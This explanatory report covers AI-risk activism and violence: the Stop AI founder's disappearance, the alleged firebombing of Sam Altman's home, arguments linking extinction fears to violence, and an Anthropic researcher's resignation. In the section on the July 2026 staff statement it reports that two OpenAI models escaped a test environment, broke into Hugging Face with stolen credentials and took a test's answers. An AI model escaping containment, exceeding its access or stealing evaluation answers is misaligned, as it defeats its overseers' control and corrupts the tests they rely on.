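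The same day, someone called 911 about a man making threats near one of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. OpenAI locked down its offices. According to Wired, the company told staff that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", and its security team added that there was no sign of an active threat. KQED reported that the authorities believed the threats came from Kirchner, but City Journal considered it unclear whether he was the man the caller described.

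Stop AI said publicly on Saturday that Kirchner's behaviour and statements had made members "fear that he might procure a weapon" to use against employees of AI companies. It also said that members still cared about him.

### The police bulletin

The San Francisco Standard later obtained an internal police bulletin from that Friday, which cited two callers who said Kirchner had threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill people at OpenAI. Hall and Kaufmyn told The Atlantic that this confused them. As far as Hall knew, Kirchner had made no direct threat against OpenAI or anyone else. The police would not comment.

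The two versions can be reconciled. Stop AI's members were calling the police that day, and a warning about what Kirchner *might* do could easily have become a report of what he had *said* he would do by the time it reached the bulletin. That would also explain the 911 call, if nobody had seen a man at OpenAI's door. But this is a guess, and the callers may equally have been other people who heard Kirchner say something that Hall did not.

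### Where he is now

Kirchner left his phone and laptop behind but took his bicycle, and Kaufmyn thought he was probably camping somewhere. In April 2026 Goldman reported that he was still missing. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared. When asked about him at her press conference, she turned to the livestream camera and said, "Sam, if you're watching this, please reach out to us."

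The founder's disappearance was still unexplained in July 2026, when Kahan (2026), in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, linked it to fears that activists would turn to violence. Stop AI had feared in November that the founder would become violent, but there is no public evidence that he has harmed anyone since he vanished.

### Why it might have happened

Friends told The Atlantic that Kirchner was suffering under the strain of his beliefs. He thought that AI smarter than people was imminent and would almost certainly kill everyone, and he often talked about the possibility that it would kill his sister. Kaufmyn said he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders". He seems to have feared more than extinction, saying in the 2024 press release that he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over people's jobs and scientific discoveries.

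Belief in imminent extinction cannot be the whole explanation, because Kaufmyn and Reichstadter shared it and both remained non-violent. Kaufmyn thought humanity might have as little as a year left. Reichstadter was at times close to tears when he spoke at her press conference, where he also said he had ended his 2025 hunger strike because his "body was beginning to shut down". Three people are too few to show how such a belief usually affects behaviour, but their cases show that people who hold it can act differently.

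The belief may still have weakened the reasons for restraint. Stop AI's proposal defends non-violence largely on the practical grounds that research had found it twice as effective and that violence "will not work". Someone who accepts that argument loses much of his reason to stay peaceful if he decides that peaceful protest is not working either. If he also thinks that everyone will soon be dead, he has no time to wait for better results. Hall's account of what Kirchner said on the Monday closely matches this reasoning. The reasoning does not apply to someone who thinks it is simply wrong to hurt people, and Kirchner had expressed a commitment to non-violence many times, which his friends had believed.

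Kirchner's temperament is another possible explanation. Friends described him as hotheaded and dogmatic, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, an older activist who had sat with Reichstadter during his fast, told The Atlantic that she "did perceive an intensity" and had advised Kirchner to tone it down. They gave these descriptions after the alleged assault, when anyone would be searching their memory for warning signs, and the same descriptions would fit many young campaigners who have never hit anyone.

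The quarrel inside the group best explains the timing. In less than three weeks, the organisation Kirchner had co-founded elected a leader who disliked his message, and he then lost an argument over that message. Hall thought the disagreement had left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared". Hall, who says Kirchner hit him, is not a neutral judge, but his account is not favourable to the group, and Kaufmyn supports the part about the meeting.

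The court case seems less important. Kirchner's co-defendants faced similar charges and appeared in court, and the only sentence so far was two weeks. The court issued the warrant after he failed to appear, so it cannot have caused him to leave, although fear of being charged over the alleged assault might have.

Isolation would explain the disappearance better than the alleged violence. Kirchner had moved from Seattle for the cause and lived for a time in the group's shared house, so losing Stop AI may have meant losing most of the people he saw. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* describes disillusioned young people "upending their lives" to join such groups. That description fits Kirchner but not Kaufmyn, who joined after decades in other campaigns and a long career in the city.

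The most likely explanation is that a quarrel with his friends set off Kirchner's crisis and his fear of extinction made the quarrel feel like a matter of life and death. His case is weak evidence for the conclusion of the movement's critics that its apocalyptic language produces violence, because so much else was going wrong for him that week.

Stop AI did what it had promised if someone turned violent. It expelled a founder, reported him to the police, alerted the companies it was trying to shut down, and publicly condemned him. PauseAI also disavowed him.

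### A different message

Hall told The Atlantic that Stop AI would become more hopeful and stress that another future was possible, "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary". One of his ideas was a worldwide general strike, held before AI had taken so many jobs that withholding labour no longer mattered. This was closer to Sharp's theory than the blockades had been, because workers have labour to withhold, but it would need far more people than Stop AI had.

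The group also began to shift its protests from companies to politicians. Kaufmyn said that even before the court ordered her to keep away from OpenAI, members had started demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who had once come to her divorce party. City supervisors are easier to meet than Sam Altman, although they cannot ban superintelligence worldwide.

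Stop AI's members and allies still used frightening language. At the press conference before the trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit Evitable is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Speaking from jail, Kaufmyn began by warning that AI systems "may kill all of us", then spoke about the war in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. She also claimed, without giving evidence, that technology executives don't care about the danger because they expect to be "uploaded and made immortal". In its written summary, Democracy Now! quoted her on surveillance, jobs and suicides as her reasons for protesting but left out her warning that AI may kill everyone.

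## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the dispute over alarming language

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a driveway gate on fire, but nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. *Criminal Complaint*, which includes a sworn statement by an FBI agent, Villalobos (2026), alleges that Moreno-Gama hit the building's glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

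Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). No court is known to have convicted him of any crime.

### The charges and the state of the case

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eight state counts over the house and three over the office. ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports that one attempted murder count concerns Altman and the other a security guard, and that the possible state sentence is 19 years to life.

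Federal prosecutors added two charges, neither of them for terrorism. Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm carries up to 10. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, which federal law counts as a firearm. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor for the district, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

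Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to an "acute mental health crisis", while District Attorney Brooke Jenkins saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes both. In May, ABC News reported that Moreno-Gama's parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. A judge granted Ward's request for an evaluation that month.

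On 8 July, the court heard that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the accused gets treatment. Ward said the defendant had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). News outlets do not seem to have reported what happened at that hearing.

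It is also unclear whether he acted alone. According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), police were looking in June for a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout for him, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Two nights after the firebombing, two other people allegedly fired shots at the same house from a car. OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with Altman, although Dee, in *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists*, wondered whether the company would say so even if it did. Because no motive is known, the shooting should not count as violence over AI.

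### What prosecutors and reporters say he wrote

Police found a three-part document on Moreno-Gama, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. As Villalobos describes it, in the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", he stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example", and he listed the names and addresses of other people who ran or funded AI companies. The second part discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine".

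A Substack newsletter in his name published six long posts between January and March. The FBI told reporters it still had work to do on the account. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), whose headline treats the accusation as proven, quotes a post called "A Eulogy for Man". The post compares the arrival of superhuman AI to encounters between human civilisations, in which the weaker side often met "conquest and genocide". It blames the situation on "a few insecure men at the top" and praises a figure called the Warrior, who is ready to die and to kill for ideas.

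Much of the first half of that argument is common among people who worry about AI, but the Warrior and the letter's talk of divine signs are not. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that months earlier he had suggested "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs" in an online chat, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of shooting the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. If the report is right, his model for violence came from a killing unrelated to AI.

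### His contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there in that time. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he held no role in the group, attended no events, joined no campaigns and got no support from it.

PauseAI also says that none of the 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but that moderators warned him about an "ambiguous" one. On 3 December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder, a moderator replied that calls for violence would lead to a ban. The moderator evidently saw that the message could be read as a call for violence, though people also use such language about peaceful actions like petitions. On Discord he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking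 machines in the *Dune* novels. The name is suggestive in hindsight, but would not have stood out much among science fiction readers.

His contact with Stop AI was even briefer. The group says he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

He was therefore in contact with both groups, but there is no public evidence that he belonged to either or that anyone in them encouraged him. Most of this account comes from the groups themselves, which have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him. But the police presumably have the messages, and prosecutors have not publicly contradicted the groups.

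PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI, told CNN in a report carried by KRDO that it was "the opposite of everything we stand for". PauseAI argued in a statement that without organised peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but that she thought it made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

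The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The nonprofit organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and is PauseAI's largest single funder.

### Who blamed the warnings

Within two days, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and technology investor, wrote that "doomers" should take "a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quotes him and Jenkins, who asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

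Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding critic of the movement, accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has never advocated violence, but objected to repeated claims of imminent extinction by people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. Young, anxious followers in search of a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence", she told Goldman.

Users of X soon pointed out that Krishnan's version would also apply to AI executives, who have said that their technology could cause disaster. If saying that AI might kill everyone is incitement, then Altman's own "lights out" remark was incitement too. Weiss-Blatt's version is harder to apply to executives, because they do not usually say that extinction is imminent and nearly certain.

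In a blog post, Altman first connected the attack with a critical New Yorker profile that he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that in the same post he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

PauseAI called attempts to tie the attack to the wider movement "as opportunistic as it is wrong". Some of these attempts surely were opportunistic, since a firebombing gives people an excuse not to answer their critics. But speakers can be asked to consider how an unstable listener will take their words without being asked to be quiet. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But Covarrubias also thought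 that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and wanted the community to work continually on preventing radicalisation.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. On this view, dismissing people's fears is more dangerous than voicing them.

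### From "everyone will die" to "violence is justified"

Nobody can get from a prediction to a justification for violence without further premises. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If AI companies carry on, they will soon cause everyone's death.
2. It is permissible to use force against people who are about to kill others, if nothing milder will stop them.
3. The people who run or work at AI companies are such people.
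4. Attacking them would make extinction less likely.
5. No peaceful action would do as well.
6. No other moral rule forbids the attack.

Yudkowsky accepts something close to the first premise and rejects the fourth. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that companies would replace any executive who was removed and that other researchers would soon make any missing discovery. If the authorities shut down one company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. Driving AI out of one country wouldn't help either, since a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly postpone everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He thinks only a law that applies everywhere could work, and that violence makes the public and politicians less willing to support one.

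He adds that greater certainty of doom doesn't change this. A parent who is 99.9% sure that a child has terminal cancer still has no reason to kill puppies, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer".

His argument is strong against an attack on a single person, but a little weaker against someone who wants only to delay AI, because campaigners need time to negotiate a treaty. *You can't trust violence*, by another advocate of reducing AI risk, argues that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent, and turn AI into a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. An attack meant to buy time for a treaty would therefore make the treaty less likely.

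Uncertainty about the effects of violence is a further reason to reject the argument. Uncertainty about the danger itself matters much less, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% rather than 90% still thinks that hundreds of millions of lives are at stake in expectation. Suppose somebody guesses that an attack would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that comes to 8,000 expected lives saved, which looks like an excellent reason to attack. But nobody can predict the effect of a crime on world politics that precisely, and if the attack instead *raises* the chance by one in a million, the same calculation gives 8,000 expected lives lost. Because the guess is multiplied by billions of lives, the result mostly reflects the error in the guess.

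Others reject violence whether or not it would work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks that violence is ineffective but writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* likewise says that such attacks work against the group's aims but "more to the point, they are morally wrong". The third premise can also be challenged on moral grounds, since a security guard or a toddler asleep in the house is not about to kill anyone.

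Yudkowsky argues against violence mostly on the grounds that it doesn't work. A moral rule against it is a stronger safeguard for anyone who loses faith in peaceful protest, as Stop AI's members say Sam Kirchner did. Yudkowsky also doesn't reject force altogether. In *Time* in 2023 he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Critics have called this incitement. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, defended the proposal against one of them, John Alioto, on the grounds that every international law is backed by some form of enforcement.

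Yudkowsky's defence is that lawful force is predictable and people can avoid it by obeying the rules, whereas nobody can tell in advance whom a lone attacker will choose. That difference is real, and most people recognise it when they pay taxes without feeling robbed. Still, a frightened reader could remember the airstrikes but forget that they were meant to enforce a treaty.

He also complains that critics treat the risk of violence as though it showed that the warning was false. He is right that it doesn't, because whether AI will kill everyone depends on facts about AI, and a true warning can still lead somebody to commit a crime. But Weiss-Blatt's argument holds even if the warning is true, since it relies only on the claim that this way of giving it makes violence more likely.

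### Testing the causal claim

Critics of the warnings have in mind two ways they could lead to violence. A listener might conclude that the risk of extinction justifies violence and act deliberately, or might become too frightened to reason. Jenkins's description of a man on a mission fits the first better, and Ward's account of psychosis fits the second. If Ward is right, the illness may also have come first and the warnings may have given it a subject, since delusions often draw on the news. In that case, a quieter debate about AI might have changed the target without preventing an attack.

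The public record is not enough to decide between these. It contains only two cases, even counting Kirchner, who is not known to have attacked any company. If such events happen at random, two cases are compatible with an underlying average of about 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. The number of people who believe that AI will probably kill everyone is also unknown.

The rate of violence among people who expect extinction would mean little without a comparison. Young men commit a good deal of violence whatever they think about AI, so researchers would need a group of similar age, sex, mental health and online habits who do not expect extinction. If one in 10,000 of the comparison group committed a serious attack each year and believing in extinction doubled the risk, a study would have to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference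 at the usual 5% threshold.

A more practical study would compare the attackers with believers who read the same forums but stayed peaceful. This could show what distinguishes the violent few, but not whether the belief itself raises the risk of violence, because everyone in the study would hold it. Researchers could also run an experiment in which some people read that extinction is certain, others read a more hopeful warning, and both groups then say whether violence is acceptable. That would measure opinions, which are much easier to shift than behaviour. No study of either kind seems to exist for AI.

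Research on extremists in other causes suggests that belief alone is a poor predictor of violence, and that isolation and mental illness seem more important. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), by the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, separates radical opinion from radical action because about 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them and some people who act have no strong ideas. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, examined 119 terrorists who acted alone and found that about 64% had told family or friends of their intention beforehand. Emily Corner and Gill later found a history of mental illness in about 32% of lone attackers but only about 3% of terrorists who belonged to groups. These researchers mostly studied Islamists, the far right and single-issue extremists, so their percentages may not carry over to AI activism.

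People also make threats over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had backed a data centre. Gibson found a note reading "No data centers" under the doormat, though the police had not confirmed a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton-based group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate political violence. So some violence over AI was to be expected even without warnings about extinction.

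If the document is Moreno-Gama's and means what it appears to mean, the warnings probably helped determine whom he blamed and why. There is no good evidence that they have made violence more common overall, but campaigners can still reduce the risk without giving up much. Speakers who say that death is certain, name the people responsible and offer no lawful way to stop them give listeners most of the argument above. PauseAI's rule against claiming certainty removes part of it.

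### Moderation and security since the attack

PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama from its Discord server after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, as the group normally does with banned users, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them. Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior". PauseAI promised to keep moderating its forums but announced no new rules, and Stop AI does not seem to have announced any either. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US already vetted its volunteers and tightly controlled its messaging.

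The frontier labs do not appear to have described any changes to their security since April, though companies rarely do. Altman, who normally keeps his family out of public view, published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would deter the next attacker.

Banning someone from a forum is a crude way to prevent violence. PauseAI itself says the dangerous person is the one acting alone with nobody urging restraint, and a forum that bans someone for talking about violence may leave him in that position. Stop AI gave Moreno-Gama a clear answer and never heard from him again. A forum open to strangers can hardly allow such talk, but its moderators could speak privately to the person, or tell the police when a remark sounds like a plan. Gill and colleagues found that most lone attackers tell someone beforehand, which suggests that this would sometimes work. In this case, a question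 about forum rules and a line about midnight were probably too little for anyone to know to do it.

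## Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the US government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help the world prepare to slow AI development. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a much blunter warning. His warning reached a far larger audience than the statement or any earlier resignation, and senior people at the labs said publicly that he was right.

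### What the lab employees asked for in July

The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

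Counts of the signatories differ because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list from the first day with 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. A day later, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave 1,224. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. According to a tally that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so these percentages probably understate support among those who build the models.

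OpenAI had recently disclosed a security breach that alarmed many people at AI labs. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All the labs might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race. But each would gain by racing if the others slowed and would fall behind by slowing if the others raced, so each races whatever it expects the others to do. An outside authority can change this by monitoring the labs and punishing any that race, which is why the signatories addressed a government instead of their own managers.

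The signatories' statement did not mention extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that they were "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying how much the bridge could improve commutes. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the vagueness as deliberate, because it let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same statement. Readers outside the industry could easily have taken the statement for a request about regulation.

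### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) describes him as a professor's son with a gift for mathematics who, while at school, came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI might escape human control. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher".

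Coxon announced his resignation on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, in a thread of seven posts. In the first he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but he did not accuse either company of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

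He then told readers not to underestimate the technology. He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that everyone had seen progress in each of these areas. The summer's events gave the most support to his claim about hacking. There was much less public evidence of AI systems acquiring power of their own.

In the third post, Coxon wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, the line that most newspapers quoted. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for journalists "to sound sensible", but that he had heard them "express fear privately". He did not name any of them. The word "could" is also vague, since people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 50%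 could both agree with the sentence.

In his fourth post, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Anthropic's founders built the company on a similar argument, but Coxon gave it as a reason to leave. On the day he posted, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released the previous Thursday.

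In the fifth post, about who should decide, Coxon wrote that the endgame "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the workplace chat program. In the sixth, he suggested a remedy that "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not say who would impose the ban, how long it would last or how anyone would enforce it.

Coxon ended by asking his former colleagues to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

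### Four months at Anthropic

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing pretraining research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", but he had been at Anthropic for only four months, as he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the next day.

Some accounts gave Coxon a shorter time at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that he joined in July and mentions critics who said he had lasted six weeks. A July start would have given him ten weeks at most. Four months fits better with his statement that he left two months before any of his shares would vest, because Anthropic's employees must work for six months before any of their equity vests. He is the source for both numbers, so neither independently confirms the other, but Anthropic could easily have exposed a false one.

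He had therefore spent all but about four months of the three years at OpenAI. Four months at Anthropic was enough to learn how colleagues talk about the danger, but a short time to judge how the company behaves under pressure. Coxon did not claim to have caught Anthropic doing anything wrong, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought the company's fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. His charge that Anthropic was not acting responsibly rested on its decision to race at all, which anyone outside the company could see.

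Coxon's main answer to people who doubt his sincerity is the unvested equity he gave up. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He would have earned the shares by working until November, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had risked shares he had already earned. The value of Coxon's shares does not seem to be public, but they could have been worth a great deal, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. He still has equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and a ban on improving models would presumably make that equity less valuable.

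### 169 million views

The post drew more than 100 million views overnight, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Axios reported over 115 million on Wednesday 9 September, and Fortune (2026) over 150 million on Thursday. By the morning of Sunday 13 September it had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to paddo, so about two-thirds of the views came within roughly a day.

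Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's of May 2024 and about 169 times as many as Mrinank Sharma's of February 2026. Lichtenberg treats the view count as more than 100 million accounts and concludes that the public is now open to the idea of an AI catastrophe. This goes too far, because one account can produce several views. Views and reposts also do not necessarily show agreement, since the post received only one like for every 214 views and some people repost things to mock them.

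### The colleagues who agreed

When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly kept quiet in public. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here". He added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

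Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His post supports Coxon's claim about private fear, though Marks gave no numbers either. He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thought researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

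People at OpenAI said similar things. Two days before the thread, Pachocki had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Afterwards he called for "extreme caution", and two OpenAI safety staff posted that they also thought the labs should slow down. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board. Axios quotes his prediction that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it" and most people could die.

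These statements show that some people near the top of both companies seriously fear extinction, which outsiders had often doubted. They are weaker evidence about how likely extinction is. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and people who work together and read the same research may make the same mistakes. Nolan compares the estimate with a 10% answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, but that survey's question had no ten-year limit.

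### Amodei agrees, but proposes something else

In a CNN interview on 13 September, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". A day earlier he had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which paddo compares with Coxon's thread. Amodei began with two of Coxon's worries: AI systems that improve themselves, "including at Anthropic", and the break-in at Hugging Face.

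Amodei disagreed with Coxon about the remedy. Coxon thought it might take a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also objected to private companies making the decision, whereas Amodei proposed that Anthropic set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by saying "I agree with Jacob", and after accepting Coxon's diagnosis he repeated the reasoning that had made Coxon leave.

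That is a little unfair to Amodei, who had already asked for a government role by signing the July statement. He also took some risk by admitting before a share sale that his product might kill everyone. But paddo has identified the important difference. If Anthropic sets its pace by its competitors, it will move fast whenever they do, and evaluators can report its speed but not change it. Coxon's proposed ban would bind everybody at once, but it would require a government willing to impose it and able to get other countries to join, and he did not explain how to find one.

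### Why this warning spread so far

Other insiders, several of them more senior than Coxon, had given much the same warning since 2023. People have offered four main explanations for why his spread so much further, and each implies something different about what else would have happened if it were true.

The first explanation for the post's spread, and the one paddo favours, is that serving staff confirmed it. On this account, Coxon's resignation alone was only a claim, but it became a disclosure when the head of alignment at the same company endorsed it with a number. Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they have been hiding once they see others do so, and each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. If this is right, the post should have spread fastest after the endorsements, and more and more employees should have come forward.

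The timing fits one of the predictions. Stanciuc's article, which quotes Hubinger, appeared at 07:33 GMT on 9 September, just after midnight in San Francisco, so Hubinger must have replied early enough for most of the 169 million views to come afterwards. The evidence for the other prediction is weaker. Only about half a dozen serving employees are on record as backing Coxon that week, far fewer than had signed the July statement. Hubinger and the others were also repeating what leading figures in AI had said for years, so it is doubtful that many insiders were revealing a secret, although the public may have learned what they thought.

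Lichtenberg emphasises public anger about data centres. Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, from opposite parties, had both moved to restrict construction. People who already resented AI companies would be quicker to believe the worst of them.

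If this explanation were right, any serious warning after the spring of 2026 should have reached many more people than one before it. Sharma's post in February, as opinion was turning, got only about a million views, which roughly fits. But the July statement came months after the change, with over a thousand signatories, and had far less effect than Coxon's resignation. The anger may have been necessary, but something else must have made the difference. Also, people who dislike data centres because of electricity bills have no particular reason to expect extinction.

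Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a related explanation that fits the timing better. He writes that earlier warnings about AI had little effect, but that the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had made people more receptive. Coxon also wrote more plainly than the July signatories. He said that AI could kill us all, while they had asked for governance tools.

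Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge a claim partly by how easily it comes to mind, so they find it more plausible when they hear it often. They then repeat it, and others hear it more often. True and false claims can spread this way equally easily, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right.

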